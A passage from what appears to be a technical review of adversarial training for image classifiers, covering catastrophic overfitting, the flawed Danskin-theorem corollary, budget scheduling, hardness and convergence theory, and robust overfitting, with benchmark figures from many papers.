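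This cannot be the only way noise helps. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which treats the noise as data augmentation, allows it to exceed ε, and does not clip the total change back to ε. With noise of up to 16 levels and a step of 8, the typical change is about 12 levels, 50% larger than in plain FGSM, but N-FGSM usually avoids collapse on standard image sets. This may be because the training images cover a wide region around each original, so the network cannot keep its loss low only at the point where a fixed step lands.

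*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start works by letting the network recover from collapses. Its experiment trained a network using plain FGSM without noise, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while random-start training collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that an early collapse is reversible, but not that a random start normally works by helping the network recover.

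### Loss of local linearity

To measure how close the loss is to linear, as FGSM assumes, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget around it. It is 1 for a linear loss and 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. (Qin and colleagues had found the same breakdown with their γ measure in networks trained on one or two attack steps.)

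They could see the cause in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become a type of edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. On a clean image most of its ReLUs were off, but slight noise switched on nearly half of them and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks.

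Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to one-step training:

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradient, not its size, so it leaves the network free to have a steep loss as long as the loss is straight. It prevented collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but it needs double backpropagation, which made training three times as slow as plain FGSM training. The quadratic upper bound of You and Lee also smooths the loss, and adds little to the training time.

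GradAlign can still collapse, as it did in all three runs of later tests at 16/255 with a different training set-up. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report these tests in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They think that lost linearity describes the collapse without explaining why it happens.

### Attack patterns as backdoor triggers

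In 2023, Zhao and colleagues proposed an explanation they call self-fitting, which revives the idea behind label leaking. They argue that FGSM patterns contain information the network can use, and that the network develops a separate pathway to process it. The rest of the network still processes the object itself, which would explain why clean accuracy does not collapse.

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting with a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. A related technique makes images "unlearnable" by adding patterns that reveal the label, so that a network learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a mild case of this second effect, with FGSM supplying the patterns.

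To test for triggers, they kept a running average of the attack patterns for each class and penalised patterns that resembled it. Random-start training at 16/255 then no longer collapsed, and the final model had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero. This is weak evidence for triggers, because penalties designed for quite different reasons also prevent collapse.

Two of their measurements fit the theory poorly. After a collapse, the patterns for different classes overlapped so much that the measured distance between them was zero, which is strange if the patterns reveal the class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of each pattern. Patterns within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a trigger should be consistent. The researchers suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions. That may be true, but it doesn't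 explain why PGD patterns do not become triggers themselves.

The backdoor comparison led to two remedies. One epoch of training on clean images reversed the collapse, although networks tended to collapse again when FGSM training resumed. The more lasting remedy was to penalise the few unusually large weights found in collapsed networks. This kept all three runs stable and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, though a competing method reached 18.06% in the same comparison.

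The same penalty also worked on unlearnable images. When the added patterns were at most 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57% with the penalty, compared with 86.32% with adversarial training. The penalty's effect on unlearnable images is the best support for a common mechanism, because it was not designed for such data.

### Watching the weights

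Most of these studies examined how the network responds to its inputs, but Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined how the weights change during training. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18, and every 100 batches saved both the network and a moving average of its weights. After each batch, this average kept 99.95% of its old value and took the remaining 0.05% from the current weights.

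The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In the run that Pan describes most closely, these changes took place within 100 batches:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout, but Pan had to recompute their normalisation statistics, without which they do no better than guessing. Three-step PGD, a weaker test, would have missed the collapse, since the robust accuracy it measured rose to 86%.

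Checkpoints at shorter intervals showed that the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. A log that records one figure per epoch does not show this warning sign.

Pan then examined the weights between the robust and the collapsed network, using 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse. For each pair, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value, mostly after 60% to 80% of the distance.

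Pan concludes that nothing in training pushes the weights back into the robust region once they leave it. The loss is flat, so its gradient is almost zero, and the weights can drift out of the region and stay out. If they drift at random, their movements largely cancel in the average of the weights, which therefore remains robust.

The flatness is less striking than it looks, because training used label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability for the correct class at about 0.64 instead of 1. Predictions that match the targets exactly still have a loss of about 1.44, while equal probabilities for all ten classes give 2.30. Around a loss of 1.8, a band of 7.5% either way is 0.27 wide, nearly a third of the difference between those two losses, so it could hide a real incentive to collapse.

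It is also unsurprising that the averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse. If the weights jumped to a new position and stayed there, the average would have covered only 5% of the distance after 100 batches and 26% after 600, well short of the point where robustness falls. Their longer-term behaviour is better evidence for Pan's account. In 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights also collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs, but had not done so by the end of training in the other seven.

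### Resetting to the averaged weights

To stop a collapse once it begins, Pan measures accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far, Pan replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. In healthy runs, accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it dipped by at least 9.6.

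The reset works with a particular training loss, which combines cross-entropy on clean images with two penalties on the difference between the class scores for clean and attacked images. Pan compared the result with published figures for other methods. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
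| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's loss with the reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan's method matches or slightly exceeds the accuracy of multi-step training in about half the time. The high accuracy comes from the loss. The reset contributed little, because it never took effect on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet and did so in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10.

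That loss is unreliable without the reset. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without it collapsed and scored about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, though Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The clearest evidence comes from a run that finished at 50.61% with a reset threshold of 8 points. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

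The method does little for plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. It reached 38.34% there, about a point more than the published figure without it. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting steadily in one direction and dragging the average along, but random movement on a flat loss does not produce a steady drift. The reset also depends on detecting the collapse, which accuracy on held-out images can miss. In one run, that accuracy stayed at 59% while accuracy on the test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

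### Adjusting the step instead

*SORA*, from June 2026, describes a method that changes the attack before the network collapses. It starts from a test of a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network's accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, and it resembles what Kurakin and colleagues noticed about a fixed ε in 2016.

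The method compares two gradients with respect to the image: g, at the point where the attack begins, and g′, at the attacked image. Training computes nearly all of g′ anyway when it updates the weights, so this costs almost nothing. From them comes a measure of straightness,

v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 if the gradient does not change along the step. If the loss is quadratic, the step that raises it most is proportional to 1/(1 − v). SORA therefore uses a largest step of 0.02/(1 − v), with v averaged over recent batches, and never more than twice the budget. At v = 0 this is about 5 levels, at v = 0.5 about 10, and above roughly 0.68 it reaches the cap of 16. Each input value then gets its own random step between zero and this maximum.

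On CIFAR-10, SORA's step was at the cap almost from the start, so adapting it had little effect. The random starts and steps must have prevented the collapse, much as in N-FGSM. Adaptation mattered more on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of tissue samples, where the step kept changing. SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack there was 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. In an ablation on the same data, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of steps lowered it only to 45.35%. These results suggest that matching the step to the curvature helped more than varying it at random.

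Neither study tests the other's method, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. There is better evidence that SORA works on unfamiliar data, since it used the same settings on six datasets. Pan had to retune the loss for each dataset, because the setting that gave 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.20% on CIFAR-100. SORA also needs no held-out images to detect trouble. However, Pan's method has stronger results on the standard benchmark and can undo a collapse that has already begun.

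### Separating the explanations

The lost-linearity and weight-drift explanations are compatible because they describe the same event, one in terms of inputs and the other in terms of weights. As the weights move, the loss around each image becomes less linear, so a single step no longer finds the worst-case change to the image. Shorter steps, GradAlign and SORA's adaptive step all keep the linear approximation accurate, whatever moves the weights.

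The disagreement is about what moves the weights. If the network learns to read labels from attack patterns, collapse should lower the training loss, so gradient descent should push the weights towards it. If the weights wander at random, collapse should bring no such reduction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double, which suggests that collapse does lower the loss, but Pan saw the loss stay flat, which suggests that it doesn't. Pan's other observations are mixed. Plain FGSM runs collapsed within three epochs of one another, and images lost their robustness in a similar order in independent runs, as one would expect if something pushes the weights. With Pan's own loss, however, it seems to be a matter of chance which runs collapse.

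Repeating the end of a plain FGSM run could help show whether training pushes the weights towards collapse or they drift there at random. One could continue the run twenty times from a few hundred batches before its collapse, with the batches in a different order each time and no label smoothing. If training pushes the weights towards collapse, the copies should move in similar directions, fail at about the same time and show a falling loss on FGSM images. If the weights drift, the copies should scatter, and some should survive much longer than others.

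Swapping attack patterns between images would test the trigger theory directly. A researcher could add the FGSM pattern computed for a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. In a network that hasn't collapsed, the pattern pushes the answer away from "cat", so if a collapsed network answered "cat" more often, the pattern must encode that label. Repeating the test at every checkpoint would show whether this effect begins before robustness falls, as it must if triggers cause the collapse.

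## Whether descending on attacked inputs lowers the worst-case loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacked inputs its search found. As the weights move, a different change to the same image may become the worst one, so the worst-case loss can rise while the loss on the attacked input falls. This could happen even if every search found a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues wrongly concluded from a 1960s theorem that it could not.

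### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, the worst-case loss is a function of the weights:

φ(θ) = the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of this function. It requires a loss that is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously as the weights and the input change. Several changes δ may tie for the highest loss. If the weights move a short distance in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

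φ′(θ; h) = the maximum over all tied δ of h·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

If only one change to the input attains the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss φ is the ordinary loss gradient at that attacked input. Training can then treat the attacked input as fixed, and each update is an exact gradient descent step on φ.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers φ, even if several inputs tie for worst, as long as that gradient is not zero. Their proof sets h equal to this gradient, g. The maximum in the formula is then at least g·g, which is positive, so a step along g raises φ. They concluded that a step against g must lower it. That would follow if φ were smooth, but a maximum of several functions can have corners, and at a corner such as the bottom of a V, φ can rise in both directions.

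Cevher, in the lecture slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, gives a simple counterexample with one weight θ and loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is therefore |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss, so an attack could choose δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, and a step against it to θ = −0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. However, θ = 0 already minimises the worst-case loss, so no step could have lowered it.

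With two weights, a step can go wrong even where a better one exists. Suppose two changes tie at a loss of 1, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). The search returns the first, and training takes a small step of size η against its gradient. To first order:

- the first loss changes by −η(1·1 + 2·2) = −5η
- the second loss changes by −η(1·1 − 2·2) = +3η

With η = 0.01, the losses become 0.95 and 1.03, so the worst-case loss has risen. A smaller η makes the rise smaller but does not remove it. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses by η.

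Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published the correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, with a counterexample that holds at any learning rate. By then other researchers had repeated the claim. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes a new attack, cites Danskin's theorem as proof that gradients at the inner maximum give descent directions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), however, notes that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. An exact search would still leave the separate problem of ties between maximisers.

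### Near ties and conflicting gradients

Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but a large enough step can also raise the worst-case loss when two losses are nearly tied. If the second loss in the example starts at 1 − g instead of 1, the step raises the worst-case loss whenever 3η is greater than g.

Near ties seem to be common, since PGD runs from different starting points end at separate local maxima with similar losses, as Cevher also shows. This pattern had reassured Mądry and colleagues about the inner maximisation, but it makes the corollary unsafe to rely on for the outer minimisation.

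A near tie does harm only if the weight gradients conflict. If the gradients had been (2, 1) and (2, −1), a step against the first would have lowered the second loss by 3η. The pattern of peaks does not show how often gradients conflict. Each update also averages over a batch, so a rise on one image may matter little. Researchers could measure how often the highest loss rises by attacking each batch again after the update, from many starting points.

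Even where gradients conflict, training can recover at the next update. After the first step in the example, the second input has the higher loss, so a new attack finds it. A step against its gradient lowers its loss by 5η and raises the other by 3η. If both losses are linear in the weights and start at 1, with η = 0.01, the first step takes them to 0.95 and 1.03, and the second takes both to 0.98. The worst-case loss therefore rises after the first step but falls below its starting value after the second.

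*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the possible slopes of φ at a corner are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs, including the gradient at any single tied input. For any convex function, repeatedly stepping against one of these slopes approaches the minimum if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, although single steps may increase the function's value. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests how the loss on freshly attacked images could fall steadily in experiments even though the corollary is false.

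Mądry and colleagues also made a weaker argument that mostly holds. PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which is the true maximum within some smaller region of the allowed changes. If no other point in that region matches it, a small enough descent step at that point lowers the worst-case loss against an attacker confined to the region. The argument doesn't guarantee anything about allowed changes outside it.

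### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Raina and colleagues, who adapted it to text, describe the update as follows:

1. Run PGD from several starting points to get several attacked versions of the batch.
2. Calculate the weight gradient for each version.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
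4. Scale this average to length 1 and step against it.

In the example, every weighted average of the gradients has the form (1, s) with s between −2 and 2. The shortest is (1, 0), and stepping against it lowers both losses. For the same distance moved, this direct path lowers the worst case about 2.2 times as much as the zigzag. In general, the shortest average, g\*, satisfies g\*·g ≥ ‖g\*‖² for every gradient g in the collection, so a small enough step against g\* lowers all the losses unless g\* is zero.

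On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD training early on, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues limit the claim about early gains to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, the setting their theory covers. Most networks trained for robustness use ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they admit that PGD training still does better on these and that current theory cannot explain why.

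Momentum might be part of the reason. It is a standard addition to gradient descent that updates the weights with a running average of recent gradients. In the example, averaging the gradients from two successive steps gives (1, 0), the direction that DDi has to compute. Cevher lists momentum, ReLUs and batch normalisation among the elements that the theory leaves out. DDi also takes about three times as much computation per update, since it uses three attacks and three weight gradients instead of one of each.

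On text, most of DDi's apparent gain in robustness came from overconfidence, but some of it seems to be real when the training attack is longer. These are the accuracies that Raina and colleagues measured on film reviews under the PWWS attack:

| Gradients per update | Attack steps | Direct attack | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |
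| 5 | 5 | 50.59% | 28.08% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.68% | 29.92% |

The ordinary network scored 20.42% under direct attack, and PGD training with five steps scored 26.70%. Neither was unusually overconfident. DDi with longer attacks therefore probably gives a modest real improvement. But five gradients per update were no better than three, even though the method is meant to work by combining more of the tied inputs.

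### How the budget changes the loss surface

Corners in the worst-case loss also make the outer problem harder in a way that depends on the budget. Liu and colleagues assumed that the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most A per unit of movement in the weights and by at most B per unit of movement in the input. They proved that for any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients of the worst-case loss satisfy

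‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

In ordinary training ε is zero, so the second term vanishes and nearby weights have similar gradients. In adversarial training the term remains, however close the two sets of weights are. This is because a small change in the weights can move the worst input from one side of the allowed set to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, and the gradient can change abruptly as a result.

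They illustrate this with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker can raise θx by up to ε|θ|, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). Its slope is (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. At ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and gradient descent still moves the weight towards negative values, which lowers the worst-case loss. At ε = 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input.

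Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Over the first 2,000 updates, larger attack budgets gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. Over the last 2,000 updates, the pattern reversed. By the end of ordinary training the gradient was almost zero, but with training on attacked inputs it stayed large and grew with the budget. The loss surface around the final weights also curved more sharply.

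They then moved the trained weights a short distance in opposite directions and attacked the images again at both points. The robust error hardly changed along a random direction, and the two attacks on each image were similar. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the error rose sharply and the attacks differed much more. This supports the idea that sudden changes in the worst-case input cause the curvature. Independently trained robust networks were also harder to connect, because paths between them passed through regions of higher worst-case loss.

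The large final gradients are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. The slope of |θ| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it remains large however close θ is to the minimum. Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about gradient sizes, but it only limits how often they are very large and does not show that they must stay large. For example, in a long enough run, fewer than about 5% exceed 10εB.

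Other studies found that some images influence the update far more than others. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that gradients are larger and vary more than in ordinary training, and this variation slows the usual optimiser. It proposes limiting each image's contribution to the batch average. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* derives a similar effect in a simplified model, where a multi-step attack exponentially amplifies the influence of inputs with large gradients.

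### Scheduling the budget

The remedy proposed by Liu and colleagues is to change the budget during training. Besides the gradual increase from zero, which can prevent a collapse to one class, their full method repeats the increase several times. On CIFAR-10, they reset the budget and the learning rate after 100 and 150 of the 200 epochs, saved the network at the end of each period, and let the three saved networks classify images together. They call this periodic adversarial scheduling. The results at 8/255 include these, with robust accuracy measured under 100 steps of the adaptive PGD attack that uses score differences:

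| Network | Budget | Used for testing | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Constant | Final network | 81.38% | 43.40% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear increase | Final network | 81.45% | 44.55% |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | Three networks | 79.00% | 49.02% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear increase | Three networks | 79.74% | 49.32% |
| VGG | Constant | Final network | 71.75% | 41.35% |
| VGG | Linear increase | Final network | 76.44% | 41.61% |
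| VGG | Constant | Three networks | 71.67% | 43.44% |
| VGG | Linear increase | Three networks | 78.12% | 44.37% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from using three networks with a periodic learning rate, which also works with a constant budget. Gradually increasing the budget adds between 0.3 and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. On VGG, an older architecture, it raises clean accuracy by five or six points. Liu and colleagues describe the method as having no computational overhead. This is true of training, but classifying an image with three networks takes three times as much computation as with one.

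The schedule also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.4, it sped up training at low learning rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit, which suggests that the difficulty early in training came from the budget.

### Hardness results

Theorists have proved that several versions of the problem are hard in the worst case. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. If they are right, no method can quickly verify every ReLU network exactly. Real ReLU networks meet the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem concerns the hardest possible networks, and training can favour ones that are easier to verify, as certified training does.

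The outer problem is also hard. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2021 that for smooth functions it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate min-max point exists, as Cevher reports. At such a point, neither player can do better by making a small move alone. If the approximation is loose enough, a local point of this kind must exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete, as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

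These results do not transfer directly to adversarial training, because ReLU networks are not smooth. The proof also relies on constraints that link the two players' choices, whereas the attacker's budget does not depend on the weights. In addition, a defender does not need an equilibrium, only weights for which the worst-case loss is low after the attacker has responded.

In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. Without an attacker, a simple linear classifier can solve the task. But no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier if it uses only approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent on batches roughly does. Low robust accuracy after training therefore does not prove that no robust weights exist. However, the task is artificial,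 and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard for the same reason.

### Convergence results

Other theorems guarantee that adversarial training succeeds under assumptions that greatly simplify the problem. Linear models are the easiest case because their worst-case loss is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. For these models, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) adapts a lemma about ordinary logistic regression to the robust loss.

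The first guarantees for neural networks assumed that the networks were extremely wide. In a wide enough network, training can fit the data while each weight hardly moves from its starting value, so the network is almost linear in its weights. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that adversarial training reaches a low loss under the attack used in training. Their proof that robust weights exist near the starting point needed an unusual activation function and a width exponential in the number of input values. In 2020, Yi Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks of polynomial width.

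Practical robust networks do not appear to train this way. Most first-layer filters in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became inactive, so the weights had moved far from their random starting values. The theorems also concern the loss on training images, and a network with a low robust loss on those images can still do badly on new ones.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives the number of updates needed to train two-layer networks of any width, from any starting weights. In place of the width assumption, it assumes that a linear classifier could separate the classes, a condition that the photographs in CIFAR-10 are far from meeting.

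Robey and colleagues objected that attackers usually maximise an upper bound on the error. Mianjy and Arora also change the loss that the attack maximises, reflecting it about the origin to get a lower bound, and prove that PGD converges on it. With the logistic loss, for example, the attacker would maximise −log(1 + exp(m)) instead of log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. At a margin of 4, the slope of the usual loss has magnitude 0.018, while that of the reflected loss has magnitude 0.982. The reflected loss therefore gives the attack a much stronger signal than the usual loss on inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

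Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that gradient methods find an equilibrium between two players who each control a wide two-layer network. The proof assumes, among other things, smooth activations and an objective that is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of input values. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also does not cover adversarial training, because the attacker there chooses a separate change for each image instead of controlling a network. A second theorem covers players who choose inputs, but only for networks with random weights, so it does not apply once training has changed the weights.

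### Min-max algorithms in 2026

Work on general min-max algorithms offers other ways to train, and in September 2026 it answered a long-standing question about speed. The simplest such algorithm takes small steps in both variables at once. For the objective θδ with no limits on either variable, the solution is θ = δ = 0, but steps of size 0.1 spiral outwards, and after 100 steps the distance from the solution is 1.64 times what it was at the start. The extragradient method takes a trial step first and then uses the gradient from the trial point, which reduces the distance to 0.61 times its starting value. Cevher notes that on harder examples, algorithms of this family can settle into patterns that contain no solution. Standard adversarial training avoids the spiral in the θδ example because it runs a new search for δ before every weight update.

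The question settled in 2026 concerns problems in which the loss can have any shape in the weights but is concave in the attacker's choice, so the attacker never faces separate peaks of different heights. Because the worst-case loss can have corners, theorists measure progress using a smoothed version of it called the Moreau envelope. For example, the envelope of |θ| is a parabola near zero, so its slope shrinks as θ approaches the minimum.

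Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved that a broad class of gradient methods needs, in the worst case, a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/τ³, or 1/τ⁶ if the gradients are noisy, where τ is the slope at which the method may stop. Making τ ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many evaluations, or a million times as many with noise. Existing algorithms matched these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the noise-free case.

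Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, removed that factor. Their algorithm updates both players together, using at most three gradient evaluations per step, without solving an inner problem each time. It is also optimal for a second measure of progress, based on the gradients for both players, for which it needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/τ^2.5.

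Adversarial training of deep networks does not meet the concavity assumption, since the loss has many peaks within the budget. The assumption would hold if the attacker had to choose from a fixed list of changes. The highest loss on such a list equals the highest weighted average of the losses, and a weighted average is linear in its weights and therefore concave. But the corners alone of the ℓ∞ budget around a CIFAR-10 image number 2^3072 (about 10^925), so no list could cover the budget.

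*A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the concavity assumption and uses a list of sampled changes. At each sample, the method adds to the loss the gain that one gradient step is guaranteed to achieve, given a limit on the curvature. The highest result is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with an error proportional to the square of the largest distance between any allowed change and the nearest sample. Without the added gain, the error is proportional to the distance itself. This greatly reduces the number of samples needed in problems with few dimensions, and the method did well on a toy example and on robust logistic regression with two small datasets. For CIFAR-10 images, however, halving the distance would still multiply the number of samples by about 10^925.

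## Whether the remaining gap comes from optimisation, data or model size

Adversarially trained networks can be almost perfectly robust on the images they learned from. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 100% on its training images and 45.8% on test images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) also reports fitting the whole training set under attack, with 47% robust accuracy on test images. For networks like these, an optimiser that reached a lower training loss would gain almost nothing.

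### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut but dropped to 48.6% by the end, although the robust loss on the training images kept falling. In this robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the training attack remains strong and the network resists it on the training images.

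Robust accuracy fell between the best epoch and the end of training by 6.6 points on house numbers, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet at 4/255, where the final figure was very unstable. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the drop. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both points, but the drop remained, so having too many weights does not seem to be the cause.

Early stopping, which saves the network as it was at its best epoch, recovers the lost accuracy. It also removed most of the apparent progress since 2017. With the same architecture and attack, early-stopped PGD training scored 57.7%, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end of training. Under AutoAttack, the scores are also close, with RobustBench listing 53.42% for early-stopped PGD and 53.08% for TRADES, though the PGD network is twice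 as wide. Using test images to choose the best epoch is a form of cheating, but 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well.

Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation. At the end of training, none of these matched early stopping. The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was a set of 500,000 extra photographs, which raised robust accuracy at the best epoch to 59.8%.

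### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) connects the problem to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In its experiments, the robust loss rose more steeply around the weights as the gap between training and test images widened. TRADES, MART and early stopping all produced flatter surroundings and smaller gaps. The paper therefore adds a second adversary, which attacks the weights:

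minimise over θ: the maximum over v of the robust loss at θ + v, with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in every layer l

A typical γ is 0.005, so the adversary may change each layer by 0.5% of its length. The limit has to be relative, because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes none of the network's outputs. Each update works like this:

1. Attack the images as usual.
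2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, within the limit.
3. Calculate the weight gradient at this worse position.
4. Go back to the original weights and apply the update there.

The method adds about 8% to training time. On a ResNet-18, it raised the best robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. At the last epoch, with γ = 0.01, it scored 54.73%, compared with 44.44% for plain PGD training. On a wide network under AutoAttack, it raised the accuracy of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. Random changes to the weights did not help.

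*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) disputes the explanation. It attributes the gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and finds that larger weight perturbations lower the best robust accuracy, apparently because the network uses up capacity resisting them. The ResNet-18 figures fit this view fairly well, since the gain is ten points at the last epoch and under three at the best one. But even the smaller gain is more than most new losses achieve. Flatness is clearly not enough by itself, because the early-stopped network had the flattest loss landscape of all but a robust accuracy of only 60% even on training images.

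Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large enough networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, provided that the classes are well separated and the budget is small enough. They also proved that some gap between training and test performance is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that training finds them. Optimisation may therefore cause part of the generalisation gap, if gradient descent picks a poor network from the many that fit the training images.

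### How many examples robustness needs

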